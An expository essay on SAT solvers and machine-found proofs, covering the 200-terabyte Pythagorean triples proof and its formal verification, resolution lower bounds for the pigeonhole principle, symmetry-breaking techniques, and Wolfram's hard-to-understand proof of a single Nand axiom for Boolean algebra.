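In a large formula, a learned clause can save the solver from repeating the same mistake in billions of places. *An Exponential Separation between Deterministic CDCL and DPLL Solvers* (2026) compares CDCL, which learns clauses, with DPLL, an older method that guesses and propagates but does not learn. On some formulas, DPLL needs exponentially more steps than CDCL.

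The core method of a SAT solver fits on a page. *The Science of Brute Force* (Heule and Kullmann, 2017) describes it as a cycle of simplifying, deciding and learning. Working solvers are much longer programs because they also need fast data structures, rules for deleting old clauses and a rule for choosing the next guess. One successful rule for choosing gives priority to the variables that caused the latest conflicts. Solvers could handle thousands of clauses in the early 1990s and now handle millions.

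If a solver finds values that satisfy a formula, anyone can substitute them and check. The answer "unsatisfiable" is harder to trust. According to *Machine-Assisted Proofs (ICM 2018 Panel)* (2018), some people were sceptical of solvers until recently because the programs were too complicated to analyse and gave no independent guarantee that this answer was right. Most solvers now print the clauses they learn, and this list is the proof. A checker can verify each clause without guessing. To check the clause "*a*", it assumes that *a* is false and propagates. Clause 1 then makes *b* true and clause 3 fails, so *a* must be true. The complete proof for the example has two lines, the clause "*a*" and then an empty clause, which nothing can satisfy.

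### Colouring the Pythagorean triples

A Pythagorean triple consists of three positive whole numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem asks whether you can colour every positive whole number red or blue without making any triple all one colour. Making odd numbers red and even numbers blue doesn't work, because 6, 8 and 10 are all blue. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for the answer in the 1980s.

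Bright, Kotsireas and Ganesh (2019) report in *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* that in 2008 two researchers coloured the numbers up to 1,344 after hundreds of hours of computing. By 2015 the record was 7,664. Some evidence suggested that the colouring could continue for ever, and researchers who had studied sums of more than two squares conjectured that it could.

The conjecture was wrong. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) showed that a valid colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. A valid colouring of all the numbers would include one of the first 7,825, so the answer to Graham's question is no.

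To put the problem to a solver, they gave each number *n* a variable *x*ₙ, true for red and false for blue. Each triple then needs two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5 they are:

- *x*₃ or *x*₄ or *x*₅
- not *x*₃ or not *x*₄ or not *x*₅

The first clause requires at least one red number and the second at least one blue number. If 3 and 5 are blue, for example, the first clause forces 4 to be red. There are 9,472 triples up to 7,825, so the formula has 18,944 clauses.

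Heule and colleagues then made the formula smaller. If a number appears in only one triple, the solver can ignore that triple, because the number can be coloured last in whichever colour the triple needs. Removing these triples leaves other numbers in only one triple, and repeating the process reduced the formula to 14,672 clauses and 3,745 variables. Red and blue are interchangeable, so the team could also fix one number as red without affecting whether a valid colouring exists. They chose 2,520, which appears in the most triples.

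A smaller problem from Heule and Kullmann shows the kind of proof that results. The task is to colour each number from 1 to 9 red or blue so that no three different numbers with *a* + *b* = *c* all have the same colour. This is possible for the numbers 1 to 8, with 1, 2, 4 and 8 red and the rest blue, but impossible for 1 to 9, and the proof takes only three cases. Since the colours are interchangeable, we can assume that 1 is blue.

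- If 3 is blue, then 2 and 4 are red (1 + 2 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4), so 6 is blue (2 + 4 = 6). Then 7 and 9 are red (1 + 6 = 7 and 3 + 6 = 9), and 2 + 7 = 9 is all red.
- If 3 is red and 5 is blue, then 4 and 6 are red (1 + 4 = 5 and 1 + 5 = 6), so 2 is blue (2 + 4 = 6). Then 7 is red (2 + 5 = 7), and 3 + 4 = 7 is all red.
- If 3 and 5 are both red, then 2 and 8 are blue (2 + 3 = 5 and 3 + 5 = 8). Then 6 and 9 are red (2 + 6 = 8 and 1 + 8 = 9), and 3 + 6 = 9 is all red.

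There are 512 ways to colour nine numbers, and these three cases cover them all. The proof for 7,825 is similar but has billions of cases.

### Splitting the problem into a million cases

CDCL works best when a short chain of learned clauses leads to a contradiction. The triples formula doesn't seem to have such a chain at the outset, so Heule and colleagues used a hybrid called cube-and-conquer. One program splits the problem into cases, called cubes, by fixing the colours of selected numbers, and keeps splitting until each case is easy. A CDCL solver then solves the cases.

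The first program chooses which number to split on by looking ahead. It tries a number in red, propagates the consequences, and measures how much tighter the formula becomes, then does the same in blue. It picks a number for which both colours have large effects, so that both halves are easier than the whole. Twenty rounds of splitting would produce about a million cases, but cases that fix the same number of colours tend to vary widely in difficulty. The team instead stopped splitting a case when its remaining formula reached a chosen degree of tightness. The resulting million cases fix between 12 and 49 numbers each. The program then split every case again, into billions of smaller ones, and the CDCL solver worked through each group in turn, keeping what it learned from one to the next.

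The first estimate for the whole job was 300,000 CPU hours (one CPU hour is one processor core running for an hour). Heule and colleagues adjusted some constants in the look-ahead rule by hand, and the total fell to about 35,000. They call these constants "magic", and the new values differ greatly from those that work best on random formulas. So although the method is easy to understand, part of its performance on this problem came from trial and error.

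The job ran on 800 cores of the Stampede supercomputer in Texas and took about two days. Finding a colouring for the numbers up to 7,824 takes about one minute on one core. Showing that no colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,825 therefore took about two million times as much computing.

### What each check establishes

The proof for 7,825 takes up almost 200 terabytes, or 14 terabytes compressed. Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte certificate instead. It lists the cases, and a solver can use it to regenerate the full proof in about 13,000 CPU hours. Checking the proof takes another 16,000.

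The team checked every part of the proof in this way, but with a checker that nobody had proved correct. Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp therefore wrote a new one in Coq, a system for writing mathematical proofs and checking them with a small trusted program. They proved in Coq that if their checker accepts a proof, the formula is unsatisfiable, and then had Coq translate the checker into an ordinary program. The checking algorithm is so simple that a Python version takes 25 lines.

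To keep the checker simple, they first had to expand the proof. For each learned clause they listed which earlier clauses to use, and in what order, so that the checker would not have to search for them. This increased the proof from 175 to 389 terabytes. Regenerating the proof took 508 CPU days, expanding it took 871, and checking it took 2,608. The total is about eleven years on one core, compared with four for solving the problem.

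They described the result as valid provided that the formula, which a 19-line program had written, correctly encodes the problem. If the program had left out a triple, the conclusion about 7,825 would still be true, because the formula was unsatisfiable even without that constraint, and adding it could not make the formula satisfiable. But if the program had added a clause for three numbers that aren't a Pythagorean triple, the 200-terabyte proof could have been valid without establishing the conclusion about 7,825.

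Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp later closed that gap in *Formally Verifying the Solution to the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem*. They stated the colouring problem in Coq and proved that the formula matches it, that the simplifications are sound, and that refuting every case refutes the whole formula. They stressed that they had found no flaw in the original work.

| Check | What it establishes | What remains on trust |
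|---|---|---|
| Testing a colouring of 1 to 7,824 on every triple | A valid colouring exists | The arithmetic of a very short program |
| The original check of the proof for 7,825 | The formula is unsatisfiable | The checker, the encoding and the way the cases fit together |
| The first check with a verified checker | The same, without relying on an unproved checker | The encoding, its simplification, Coq and the computer |
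| The later proof about the encoding | The formula stands for the colouring problem as written in Coq | Coq, its translation into ordinary code, the computer, and a person's reading of the Coq statement |

The last item in the table can't be eliminated. Someone has to read a few lines of Coq and confirm that they state the problem as Graham meant it. For this problem, that is easy and takes far less effort than reading the proof would.

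### Why 7,825?

The method and the encoding are easy to understand, and so is any single line of the proof, since it follows from earlier lines by propagation. But nobody can explain as clearly why the colouring becomes impossible at 7,825 and not at 6,000 or 20,000.

Heule and colleagues did find part of a reason. They looked at what all the valid colourings of the numbers up to 7,824 have in common. Once 2,520 is red, 2,304 of the numbers have the same colour in every valid colouring. Among them, 5,180 and 5,865 are always red, and 625 and 7,800 are always blue. But

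5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825² and 625² + 7,800² = 7,825².

The first triple forces 7,825 to be blue and the second forces it to be red.

Anyone can follow this argument, and it shows exactly where the contradiction arises. But it depends on the claim that those four numbers have the same colours in every valid colouring, and only the computer search supports that claim. One valid colouring leaves 1,567 of the numbers free to be either colour, so there are at least 2¹⁵⁶⁷ valid colourings. The argument doesn't explain why 5,180 is fixed when so many other numbers are free, so the original mystery remains in another form.

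A short proof might not have helped much. The three cases for the numbers 1 to 9 fit in a paragraph and leave no doubt, but a reader who follows them may still not know what is special about nine. To learn that, they would have to find a pattern across similar problems. With a short proof, a person can at least look for the pattern by hand.

The triples proof is also compact in the sense that its Kolmogorov complexity is low for its size. The 19-line encoder, the solvers and their settings would be enough to regenerate it, and together they are tiny compared with 200 terabytes. The proof is a clear example of an object whose short description doesn't help people understand it. The description gives a method for finding the proof, and people already understood that method before anyone ran it.

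### Is it mathematics?

*Nature* subtitled its report on the result "but is it really maths?", as reproduced in UT Austin's *Marijn Heule Uses Texas' Stampede Supercomputer to Crack 200-Terabyte Math Proof* (2016). In a 2025 interview, Quanta Magazine's *To Have Machines Make Math Proofs, Turn Them Into a Puzzle*, Heule recalls that the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers called it "the most disgusting proof ever". The complaint is that a brute-force proof doesn't help anyone understand the problem and is hard to generalize. In the paper that announced the result, Heule, Kullmann and Marek themselves described such proofs as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view.

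In *The Science of Brute Force*, Heule and Kullmann defended these proofs partly on the grounds that people often need to know whether something is true more than why. For example, checking whether a railway signalling system can ever reach a dangerous state is much like searching for a colouring with no single-coloured triple, and engineers want a checked proof that no such state exists. This defence is strong for railways but weaker for mathematics, where people value proofs partly for ideas they can use elsewhere. The main idea that carried over from the triples problem was cube-and-conquer, a search method.

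Heule and Kullmann also argue that there may be no better proof to find. They call a short, provable statement "alien" if all its proofs are very long. In their view, the exact limit of 7,825 qualifies. There are far too many colourings for a computer to check one by one, so the solver used a set of cases that nobody designed. The four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map, doesn't quite qualify, because people designed its hundreds of cases and a computer only checked them. Heule and Kullmann expect that the exact limit will still need a computer even if someone finds a short proof that the colouring must fail somewhere.

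With three colours, the situation may be even worse. Heule and Kullmann report a valid three-colouring of the numbers up to ten million. They think that if there is a limit beyond that, proving it might never be feasible.

No one has shown that the triples result lacks a short proof, and the failure to find one so far is only weak evidence that none exists. The history of an older problem suggests that an ordinary proof could still follow. Paul Erdős considered infinite sequences in which each term is +1 or −1, and sums of terms taken at regular intervals, such as the third, sixth, ninth and so on. He conjectured that in any such sequence, some of these sums get as far from zero as you like. A group of mathematicians looked for long sequences whose sums stay between −2 and 2 and couldn't get past 1,124 terms. Bright and colleagues report that Gowers was convinced this was the maximum. In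 2014 a SAT solver found a sequence of 1,160 terms and proved that 1,161 was impossible. A year later, Terence Tao proved the whole conjecture by ordinary mathematics.

Tao's proof explains why the sums can't stay small for ever, but it doesn't explain the number 1,160, for which we still rely on the solver. With the triples, too, a mathematician might one day explain why every colouring eventually fails without giving a better reason for 7,825 than we have now.

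Heule has since become more forthright, telling Quanta Magazine that understanding in mathematics is "highly overrated" and that mathematicians should value trust more. He pointed out that no one alive understands all of mathematics and that people build on theorems others have checked. But in ordinary mathematics somebody usually understood each piece at the time, while nobody has ever understood the triples proof.

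### What mathematicians still contribute

Solvers have settled other old problems since then. In 2017 Heule showed that five colours are enough to colour the numbers 1 to 160, but not 1 to 161, so that no solution of *a* + *b* = *c* is all one colour. The proof took up two petabytes, ten times as much as the triples proof, and needed 36 CPU years to check. The Quanta Magazine interview also mentions results on Keller's conjecture in seven dimensions and on the "empty hexagon" problem in geometry.

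Heule says these results depended on mathematicians' years of earlier work on the problems, and that he would have got nowhere starting alone. An example from Bright and colleagues shows how much a single piece of mathematics can help. Williamson matrices are sets of four *n* by *n* grids of +1s and −1s. Each grid is symmetric, each of its rows is the row above shifted along by one place, and the squares of the four grids add up to a simple fixed matrix. An ordinary SAT solver searched the even values of *n* up to 30.

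The improvement came from an old fact about such grids. The first row of a grid determines a list of non-negative numbers that measure how strongly the row repeats at different frequencies. In a valid set of four grids, the four numbers at each frequency add up to exactly 4*n*. A grid with any number above 4*n* therefore can't belong to a valid set, and the solver can reject it without looking at the other three. Bright and colleagues connected the solver to a computer algebra program that runs this test and returns a new clause whenever a grid fails. They reached size 70, where the search space is about 10²⁵ times as large as at size 30.

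This runs against a simple reading of Sutton's bitter lesson. More computing alone could not have covered a factor of 10²⁵, and a fact with a half-page proof accounted for most of the reduction. The search was still necessary, since the fact didn't show which grids were valid.

People still adapt solvers to particular problems, as in *Improving SAT Solvers on Orthogonal Latin Square Problems* (2026). Heule hopes to automate more of this. He proposes that a language model divide a conjecture into smaller statements and translate them into formulas. A solver would then prove them or return counterexamples, and the proof checker Lean would confirm that the smaller statements together imply the original conjecture. The translation is the weak point, as it was for the triples, and a language model is more likely to get it wrong than a 19-line program that people can read.

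### Why solvers do so well on industrial formulas

Most SAT formulas come from industry. To check a chip design, for instance, engineers write a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some sequence of steps, up to a chosen length, breaks a safety requirement. Solvers often solve such formulas quickly, even when they have millions of clauses. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Hecher, Fichte and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this success with SAT's reputation as the standard example of a hard problem.

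There is no contradiction, because NP-completeness is about the hardest formulas, and engineers don't choose formulas to be as hard as possible. This implies that industrial formulas are special in some way but doesn't explain how. Researchers have been trying for years to explain it, and *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (2026) reviews why their earlier answers fall short.

One answer was that an industrial formula has a small "backdoor", a set of variables that, once given values, make the rest of the formula easy to solve. Theorems show that a small backdoor makes a formula easy, but industrial formulas often have large ones, and backdoor size is a poor predictor of how long a solver takes. Another answer was that the variables form communities, with many clauses inside each group and few between groups. Most industrial formulas have this structure, and a program that exploits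 it can speed up a solver, but neither fact proves that such formulas are easy.

The newest candidate is the "proofdoor". Roughly, a formula has a small proofdoor if a solver can refute it one piece at a time and carry only a short summary from each piece to the next. *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors* (2026) compares families of formulas whose solving time grows in proportion to their size with families whose solving time grows exponentially. Proofdoors distinguished the two kinds, which the older measures couldn't do. Scrambling the easy formulas made their proofdoors larger and slowed the solver down.

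The scrambling experiment is better evidence than a correlation because it changed the formulas and the solving speed changed with them, although scrambling may also have altered other things. The proposal is also only months old. It would explain why some formulas have short proofs that a solver can find, but not why circuits and software so often produce such formulas.

*Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* also proves that no program can take a description of an arbitrary family of formulas and decide whether the family has proofs of reasonable length. This resembles the result that no program can compute every string's Kolmogorov complexity. Both results rule out only a universal method, so people may still be able to explain the particular formulas that engineers write.

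In the meantime, using SAT solvers remains partly experimental. *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery* (2024) reports that the solver with the best average performance isn't always best for a given kind of problem, so users can often do better with a collection of solvers. The fastest parallel systems run several solvers at once and let them share the clauses they learn.

Theory explains solvers' failures better than their successes. Whenever a CDCL solver finds a formula unsatisfiable, its learned clauses amount to a proof that uses only one simple rule, the one that combined clauses 1 and 3 in the small example. If every such proof of a formula's unsatisfiability is very long, the solver must take a very long time, however good its guesses are. Mathematicians have proved that such formulas exist, and some of them express obvious facts.

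## The pigeonhole principle: a short proof that solvers miss

The pigeonhole principle is the best-known of these obvious facts. If *n* + 1 pigeons live in *n* holes, at least two pigeons share a hole. The proof takes one line. If no hole held more than one pigeon, the holes would hold at most *n* pigeons, but there are *n* + 1. The argument is the same for ten holes or ten million, but an ordinary SAT solver's work grows exponentially with the number of holes.

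### Nine clauses for three pigeons

Take pigeons A, B and C and two holes. Let *a*₁ be true if A is in hole 1, *a*₂ be true if A is in hole 2, and so on for the others. The formula has nine clauses:

1. *a*₁ or *a*₂
2. *b*₁ or *b*₂
3. *c*₁ or *c*₂
4. not *a*₁ or not *b*₁
5. not *a*₁ or not *c*₁
6. not *b*₁ or not *c*₁
7. not *a*₂ or not *b*₂
8. not *a*₂ or not *c*₂
9. not *b*₂ or not *c*₂

Clauses 1 to 3 put each pigeon in at least one hole. Clauses 4 to 6 stop any two pigeons from sharing hole 1, and clauses 7 to 9 do the same for hole 2. The clauses allow a pigeon to take both holes, but that would only leave less room for the others. The formula is unsatisfiable because three pigeons can't fit in two holes without sharing.

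The formula for eleven pigeons and ten holes has 110 variables and 561 clauses. Eleven clauses, one per pigeon, require each pigeon to have a hole, and the other 550 prevent each of the 55 pairs of pigeons from sharing any of the ten holes. This is tiny compared with the industrial formulas with millions of clauses that solvers often handle quickly.

### Why resolution proofs grow so fast

The simple rule behind clause learning is called resolution. It takes two clauses, one containing a variable and the other containing its negation, and joins what is left of them. Clauses 1 and 4, for example, give "*a*₂ or not *b*₁", which means that if B is in hole 1, A must be in hole 2. Three more steps rule out hole 1 for B:

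- Adding clause 8 gives "not *b*₁ or not *c*₂".
- Adding clause 3 gives "not *b*₁ or *c*₁".
- Adding clause 6 gives "not *b*₁".

The same four steps with the holes swapped give "not *b*₂". Two final steps combine these results with clause 2 and leave the empty clause, so the whole proof takes ten steps.

This is a proof by cases, and the number of cases grows quickly with the number of holes. With ten holes, there are 3,628,800 ways to give the first ten pigeons separate holes, and each leaves no empty hole for the eleventh. A resolution proof can deal with many cases at once, but Haken (1985) proved in *The intractability of resolution* that no polynomial in the length of the formula bounds the length of its shortest resolution proof.

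A simplified version of the argument starts from arrangements that put *n* of the pigeons in separate holes and leave one out. Worrell's lecture notes on the theorem use the same arrangements. Each arrangement breaks exactly one clause of the formula, the one that gives the left-out pigeon a hole. The argument scores each clause in a resolution proof by the smallest number of pigeons whose clauses guarantee it in all these arrangements. The starting clauses score 0 or 1, and the final, empty clause scores *n* + 1. A resolution step can at most add two scores together, so the scores can't jump from below a third of *n* + 1 to above two thirds, and some clause must score in between.

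That clause has to be long. Take a pigeon P that it depends on and a pigeon Q that it doesn't. In some arrangement with P left out, the clause is false. If P takes Q's hole and Q is left out instead, the clause becomes true, so it must contain something about that hole. Going through every such pair shows that the clause covers more than a fifth of all the possible placements of a pigeon in a hole. (This counts "Q is not in hole 5" as "one of the others is in hole 5", which means the same thing when every hole is full.)

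Suppose a proof has only a few long clauses. Some placement must occur in a large share of them. Fixing that placement makes those clauses true, so they drop out and leave a proof for one fewer pigeon and one fewer hole. After a modest number of repetitions, no long clauses would be left, but the remaining formula would still be big enough to need one. The number of long clauses must therefore grow exponentially with *n*. Dantchev's *On Resolution Complexity of Matching Principles* traces this use of clause length back to Haken's paper.

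Some accounts call Haken's bound exponential, but Cook and Pitassi (1990), in *A Feasibly Constructive Lower Bound for Resolution Proofs*, call it superpolynomial and credit later researchers with exponential bounds. The descriptions differ because Haken's bound is exponential in the number of holes but somewhat less than exponential in the length of the formula, which grows roughly as the cube of the number of holes.

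The theorem concerns large *n*, but in practice the effect appears at small *n* too. In *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle*, Grosof, Zhang and Heule (2022) gave the formula to two leading solvers, CaDiCaL and Kissat, and allowed ten minutes for each size. The proofs grew exponentially, even when a more compact encoding of "at most one pigeon per hole" made them shorter. For up to seven holes, a trimmed CaDiCaL proof is the shortest known. Beyond ten, the solvers' proofs are far longer than the one Stephen Cook constructed by hand in 1976.

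### Cook's new variables

Cook used extended resolution, which keeps the resolution rule and also lets the prover introduce a new variable at any point as an abbreviation for some combination of existing ones. This can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, because the values of the existing variables determine the value of the new one.

Cook's idea was to remove the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in the last hole, it moves to the hole the last pigeon left. So if *n* + 1 pigeons could each have their own hole among *n*, then *n* pigeons could each have their own hole among *n* − 1.

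With three pigeons, the step removes C and hole 2. The new variable *a*′ stands for "A is in hole 1 after the move" and is true exactly when *a*₁ is true or both *a*₂ and *c*₁ are. The variable *b*′ is the same for B. Resolution can then derive three clauses:

- "*a*′". If A wasn't in hole 1, it was in hole 2. Then C must have been in hole 1, and A has moved there.
- "*b*′", for the same reason.
- "not *a*′ or not *b*′". There are four ways for both to be true, depending on which of the two pigeons moved, and they break clauses 4, 5, 6 and 7 respectively.

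These clauses are the pigeonhole formula for two pigeons and one hole, and they immediately contradict each other. With ten holes, the proof repeats the step nine times to get down to one hole.

Grosof and colleagues worked out exactly how many clauses Cook's proof adds when a program writes it in the standard format for SAT proofs. They also shortened it by using their more economical encoding in the smaller formulas. Their formulas give these counts:

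| Holes | Clauses in the original formula | Clauses added by Cook's proof | Clauses added by the shortened proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 561 | 3,685 | 2,092 |
| 100 | 505,101 | 26,169,100 | 2,456,527 |

For large *n*, the length of Cook's proof grows as the fourth power of the number of holes, and that of the shortened proof as the cube. Nobody would read 26 million clauses, so a proof of polynomial length can still be far too long for a person to follow. This proof is understandable because it repeats a single definition, so anyone who has followed the move from two holes to one can predict the rest.

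The pigeonhole principle also has short proofs that don't need new variables. In *Polynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle*, Buss (1987) found proofs of polynomial size in Frege systems, which are close to the logic in ordinary textbooks. Each line of a Frege proof can be any logical formula, whereas resolution allows only clauses.

### Why solvers don't find Cook's proof

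The standard format already permits new variables, so a solver could print Cook's proof and a checker would accept it. The hard part is finding the right definition. There are endless combinations to abbreviate, most of them useless, and a definition like Cook's becomes useful only after many further steps. Buss and Thapen (2019), in *DRAT and Propagation Redundancy Proofs Without New Variables*, reported that there was no broadly applicable method for choosing useful definitions. GlucosER, a clause-learning solver that does introduce new variables, had limited success. *Extended Resolution Clause Learning via Dual Implication Points* (2024) is a more recent attempt.

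Most other work avoids new variables and gives the solver a stronger kind of reasoning. One approach is to let it count. If we write true as 1 and false as 0, clause 4 becomes *a*₁ + *b*₁ ≤ 1, and clauses 5 and 6 have the same form. Adding the three gives 2*a*₁ + 2*b*₁ + 2*c*₁ ≤ 3. Dividing by 2 gives *a*₁ + *b*₁ + *c*₁ ≤ 1½, and since the sum is a whole number, it is at most 1. So hole 1 holds at most one pigeon. The same is true of hole 2, so there are at most two placements. But adding clauses 1 to 3 shows that there must be at least three, which is a contradiction.

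The one-line counting proof can be written in cutting planes, a proof language whose lines are inequalities. Hirsch (2026), in *Boolean Satisfiability*, includes short cutting-planes proofs of the principle among his lecture topics. To find such a proof, however, a solver has to detect that a long list of "not both" clauses amounts to a limit on a sum. Randal Bryant, Armin Biere and Marijn Heule built a solver that reasons with such sums and translates its work into the standard format. Grosof and colleagues report that its pigeonhole proofs grow only as the cube of *n*, but start out so large that they aren't smaller than Cook's until *n* reaches 128.

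### Breaking symmetry

Those 3,628,800 ways to place ten pigeons in ten holes are all the same case with the holes relabelled. Symmetry breaking adds clauses that leave only one or a few representatives of each group of equivalent cases. Heule, Kullmann and Marek did this on a small scale for the Pythagorean triples problem by fixing the colour of one number.

*Orbitopal Fixing in SAT* (Anders, Codel and Heule, 2026) adapts a stronger version from another branch of optimization. For five pigeons and four holes, it puts pigeon 1 in hole 4, since the pigeon needs a hole and the holes are interchangeable. Pigeon 2 is then either in hole 4 too or in one of the other three, which are still interchangeable, so the method rules out holes 1 and 2 for it. It also rules out hole 1 for pigeon 3. Propagation then finishes the proof without any guesses. Pigeon 2 must go in hole 3, pigeon 3 in hole 2 and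 pigeon 4 in hole 1, which leaves no hole for pigeon 5.

The team tried this and two related rules on 137 highly symmetric formulas, including pigeonhole ones. CaDiCaL's average time fell from 3,139 seconds to 1,250, though they don't give a separate figure for pigeonhole. On 5,344 formulas from two decades of solver competitions, the average fell by only about 6 per cent, from 1,608 seconds to 1,505. But 67 of these formulas, which CaDiCaL alone couldn't solve in 5,000 seconds, were solved after no more than a second of preprocessing. A lot of their apparent difficulty came from the solver repeating work. These 67 are a little over 1 per cent of the collection. The share with some overlooked shortcut could be larger, because the method only detects certain kinds of symmetry.

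Solver developers were slow to adopt symmetry breaking partly because competitions require checkable proofs. In *Faster Certified Symmetry Breaking Using Orders With Auxiliary Variables*, Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues (2025) explain that for years nobody knew how to justify breaking many symmetries at once in the competition format. A stronger format made this possible in 2023 but was slow on large formulas, so they added auxiliary variables to the proofs to speed it up. On 982 competition formulas with at least one symmetry, their tool produced proofs for all of them, and a checker confirmed 893 within its limits. The older method produced 930 proofs, of which 806 were confirmed.

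*Solving SAT By Computing A Stable Set Of Points In Clusters* (2025) uses symmetry to shorten the certificate by grouping assignments that differ only in how the pigeons and holes are labelled. A group can contain exponentially many assignments, but for *m* holes, 2*m* + 1 groups are enough to show that the formula is unsatisfiable. For ten holes, that is 21 groups.

### Clauses that hold without loss of generality

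Mathematicians often simplify a proof by assuming something "without loss of generality". Heule, Kiesl and Biere (2019), in *Strong Extension-Free Proof Systems*, turned this kind of reasoning into rules that a program can check. The best-known rule lets a solver add a propagation-redundant clause. Such a clause need not follow from the formula, but it must come with instructions for changing any solution that violates it into one that satisfies it, and the checker must be able to confirm by propagation that these instructions work.

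Suppose a solution had A in hole 2 and C in hole 1. Swapping the two pigeons would give another solution, so the solver can rule out the first by adding the clause "not *a*₂ or not *c*₁". If A is in hole 2, the new clause keeps C out of hole 1 and clause 8 keeps C out of hole 2, so A can't be in hole 2. The same argument applies to B, so both must be in hole 1, which is not allowed. The proof uses the same swap as Cook's and needs no new variable.

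The proofs remain short as the number of holes grows. Grosof and colleagues put them at about 3.3*n*³ clauses after translation into the standard format, slightly longer than their own proofs at 2.5*n*³. Heule, Kiesl and Biere's team also built a solver that learns such clauses as it runs, and it proved the pigeonhole principle automatically. Buss and Thapen note that it is much faster than ordinary clause learning, but its search time still appears to grow exponentially. A later version, SaDiCaL, found short proofs using decision rules that people had written for the pigeonhole problem and a similar puzzle about covering a chessboard with dominoes. It performed much worse after small changes in the encoding.

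The clauses are also hard to find. *Learning Short Clauses via Conditional Autarkies* (Shah, Byrnes and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing solvers must run a check that is itself NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as SAT in general. The paper proposes a new technique for learning these clauses.

In all of these methods, people supplied the important idea. They knew that pigeons can be counted and holes relabelled, so they wrote programs to look for sums and symmetries. These programs also help with other problems, as the 67 competition formulas show. But they don't invent the concept a new problem needs, whereas Cook did so with one definition.

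### How much the example proves

The pigeonhole formula is a proven case in which the length of a proof depends on the language it is written in and is almost no guide to how hard the fact is to understand. Someone who saw only a solver's output for a few dozen holes might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the result had no simple explanation. The Pythagorean triples result, which has a 200-terabyte proof, could also have a simple explanation. The solver that produced the proof searched mainly for resolution steps, and nobody has shown that a proof with well-chosen definitions would have to be long.

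But there are reasons to doubt that the Pythagorean triples problem is like the pigeonhole problem. The pigeons are interchangeable, and so are the holes, while the only symmetry that Heule, Kullmann and Marek used for the triples was swapping red and blue. People also knew the counting proof long before anyone wrote the pigeonhole formula, but nobody has a similar idea about the number 7,825 that a better proof language could express.

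Ramsey numbers lie in between. Any group of 18 people includes four who all know each other or four who are all strangers, and this can be written as a SAT problem much like colouring the triples. Anders, Codel and Heule mention a very short proof that uses a generalization of the propagation-redundant rule. They don't know whether this approach extends to larger cases, even though the people are interchangeable, like the pigeons.

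There is also no general guarantee that a short proof exists. Some proof language might give every unsatisfiable formula a short proof that is quick to check, but whether one does is an open question, equivalent to whether NP equals co-NP. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. If they are right, every language whose proofs are quick to check has some formulas with only long proofs, much as most functions have no compact form. Yet nobody has proved that any particular family of formulas needs long proofs in extended resolution.

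## Machine-found proofs that are checked before they are understood

People knew why the pigeonhole principle is true long before any solver struggled to prove it. By contrast, the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram has a theorem that a program proved in 2000. Computers can recheck every step of the proof, but Wolfram says that nobody, himself included, has made much headway in understanding it.

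### One axiom for logic

The theorem is about Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false. A single operation called Nand is enough to express all of it. Here *a·b* is false when *a* and *b* are both true, and true otherwise, so *a·a* means "not *a*". Wolfram (2025), in *Who Can Understand the Proof?*, recalls that people had wondered for more than a century how simple the axioms could be. He found that one equation will do:

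*((a·b)·c)·(a·((a·c)·a)) = c*

Nand obeys this, and the check is easy. If *c* is false, both halves of the left side are true, so their Nand is false. If *c* is true, the first half amounts to "*a* and *b*" and the second to "not *a*". These can't both be true, so their Nand is true.

The hard part is showing that every other law of Boolean algebra follows from this equation alone. Wolfram listed simple candidate axioms exhaustively, threw out those that could not work, and gave the rest to an automated theorem prover. From this equation, the prover derived in 307 steps a set of axioms from 1913 that mathematicians already knew to be sufficient. Wolfram printed a version of the proof in his 2002 book, using 4-point type to fit it on two pages.

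The prover builds the proof by combining pairs of equations, called lemmas, into new ones. Suppose it already has a simpler lemma than most in the real proof, *(a·a)·(a·b) = a*. This holds whatever *a* and *b* stand for, so the prover can put *x·x* for *a* and *x·y* for *b*:

*((x·x)·(x·x))·((x·x)·(x·y)) = x·x*

The second half of the left side is the same lemma, with *x* and *y* as its letters, so that half equals *x*. That leaves a new lemma, *((x·x)·(x·x))·x = x·x*. Wolfram calls this step bisubstitution because the prover may have to replace letters in both lemmas before they fit together. In ordinary substitution, one lemma matches part of the other as it stands.

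Wolfram concentrated on the 104 steps the prover takes to reach *a·b = b·a*, because much of the work is done by then. The early steps are mostly bisubstitutions, which tend to produce longer equations, and the later ones are mostly ordinary substitutions, which tend to shorten them. The second round of bisubstitution alone can produce 31,431 new lemmas, of which the proof uses 13.

### Looking for meaning in 104 steps

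Wolfram tried to make sense of the proof by first replacing each lemma with the steps that prove it, until only the original axiom was left. This expanded the proof from 104 steps to 83,314, and the expressions near the middle grow to 63,245 symbols.

He then looked for a better vocabulary. Naming the most common combinations of Nands would not have compressed the proof much, so he had the prover derive 1,341 facts about Nand from the axiom and looked for lemmas that kept recurring, as famous theorems do in human mathematics. The proofs used about 200,000 lemmas, of which only about 1,200 were different, and 49 appeared in every proof. These 49 come at the start of each proof and include some very long equations. With all 49 added as axioms, the proof of *a·b = b·a* still took 51 steps and was no easier to follow.

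Wolfram also tried to work out what each lemma is about by checking which of the 16 possible operations on true and false satisfy it. The axiom holds for two of them and *a·b = b·a* holds for eight. He hoped that the lemmas in between would allow more operations in some orderly way, but they didn't. He also tried language models, which either wrote false proofs, in one case by assuming that the brackets don't matter, or wrote a general essay around the correct proof he had given them. These models dated from around January 2025, so their failure is only weak evidence about current ones.

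Wolfram doubts that anyone will find an explanation. He thinks the theorem probably just happens to be true, and that this is a case of computational irreducibility, his term for a process whose outcome can't be learned any faster than by going through the steps.

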